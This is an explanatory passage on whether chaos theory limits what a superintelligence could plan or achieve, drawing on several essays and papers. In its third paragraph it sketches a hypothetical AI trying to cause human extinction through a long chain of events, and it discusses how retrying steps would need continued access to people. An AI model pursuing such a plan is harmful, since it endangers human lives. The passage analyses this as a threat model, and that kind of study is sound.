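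Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, proved that small changes to some chaotic systems can have a large effect on their long-run behaviour, so even a very small error in a model can matter. In financial markets, traders who discover a pattern may remove it by trading on it.

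An intelligent system could also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details, as a reader suggested in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. People already do this. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* notes that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, it would rule out human achievements too. The essay argues that the important question is how much predictable structure remains for a superintelligence to use. Chaos theory doesn't settle this, because a system can be chaotic in some respects and very regular in others.

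Some plans are unlikely to work however clever the planner is. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that tries to cause human extinction by saying something that changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events. Even if each of ten steps had a 90% chance of going as planned, the chain would succeed only about 35% of the time. A planner that could check each step and retry would do much better, but it would need continued access to the people involved.

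Tolerating errors can also be wasteful. If a hurricane might hit any one of five cities, evacuating all five protects everyone, but four of the evacuations are unnecessary. Some goals also allow no error. If a ball has to hit a particular disk on its thirtieth bounce and nobody can touch it after launch, no plan will do much better than chance.
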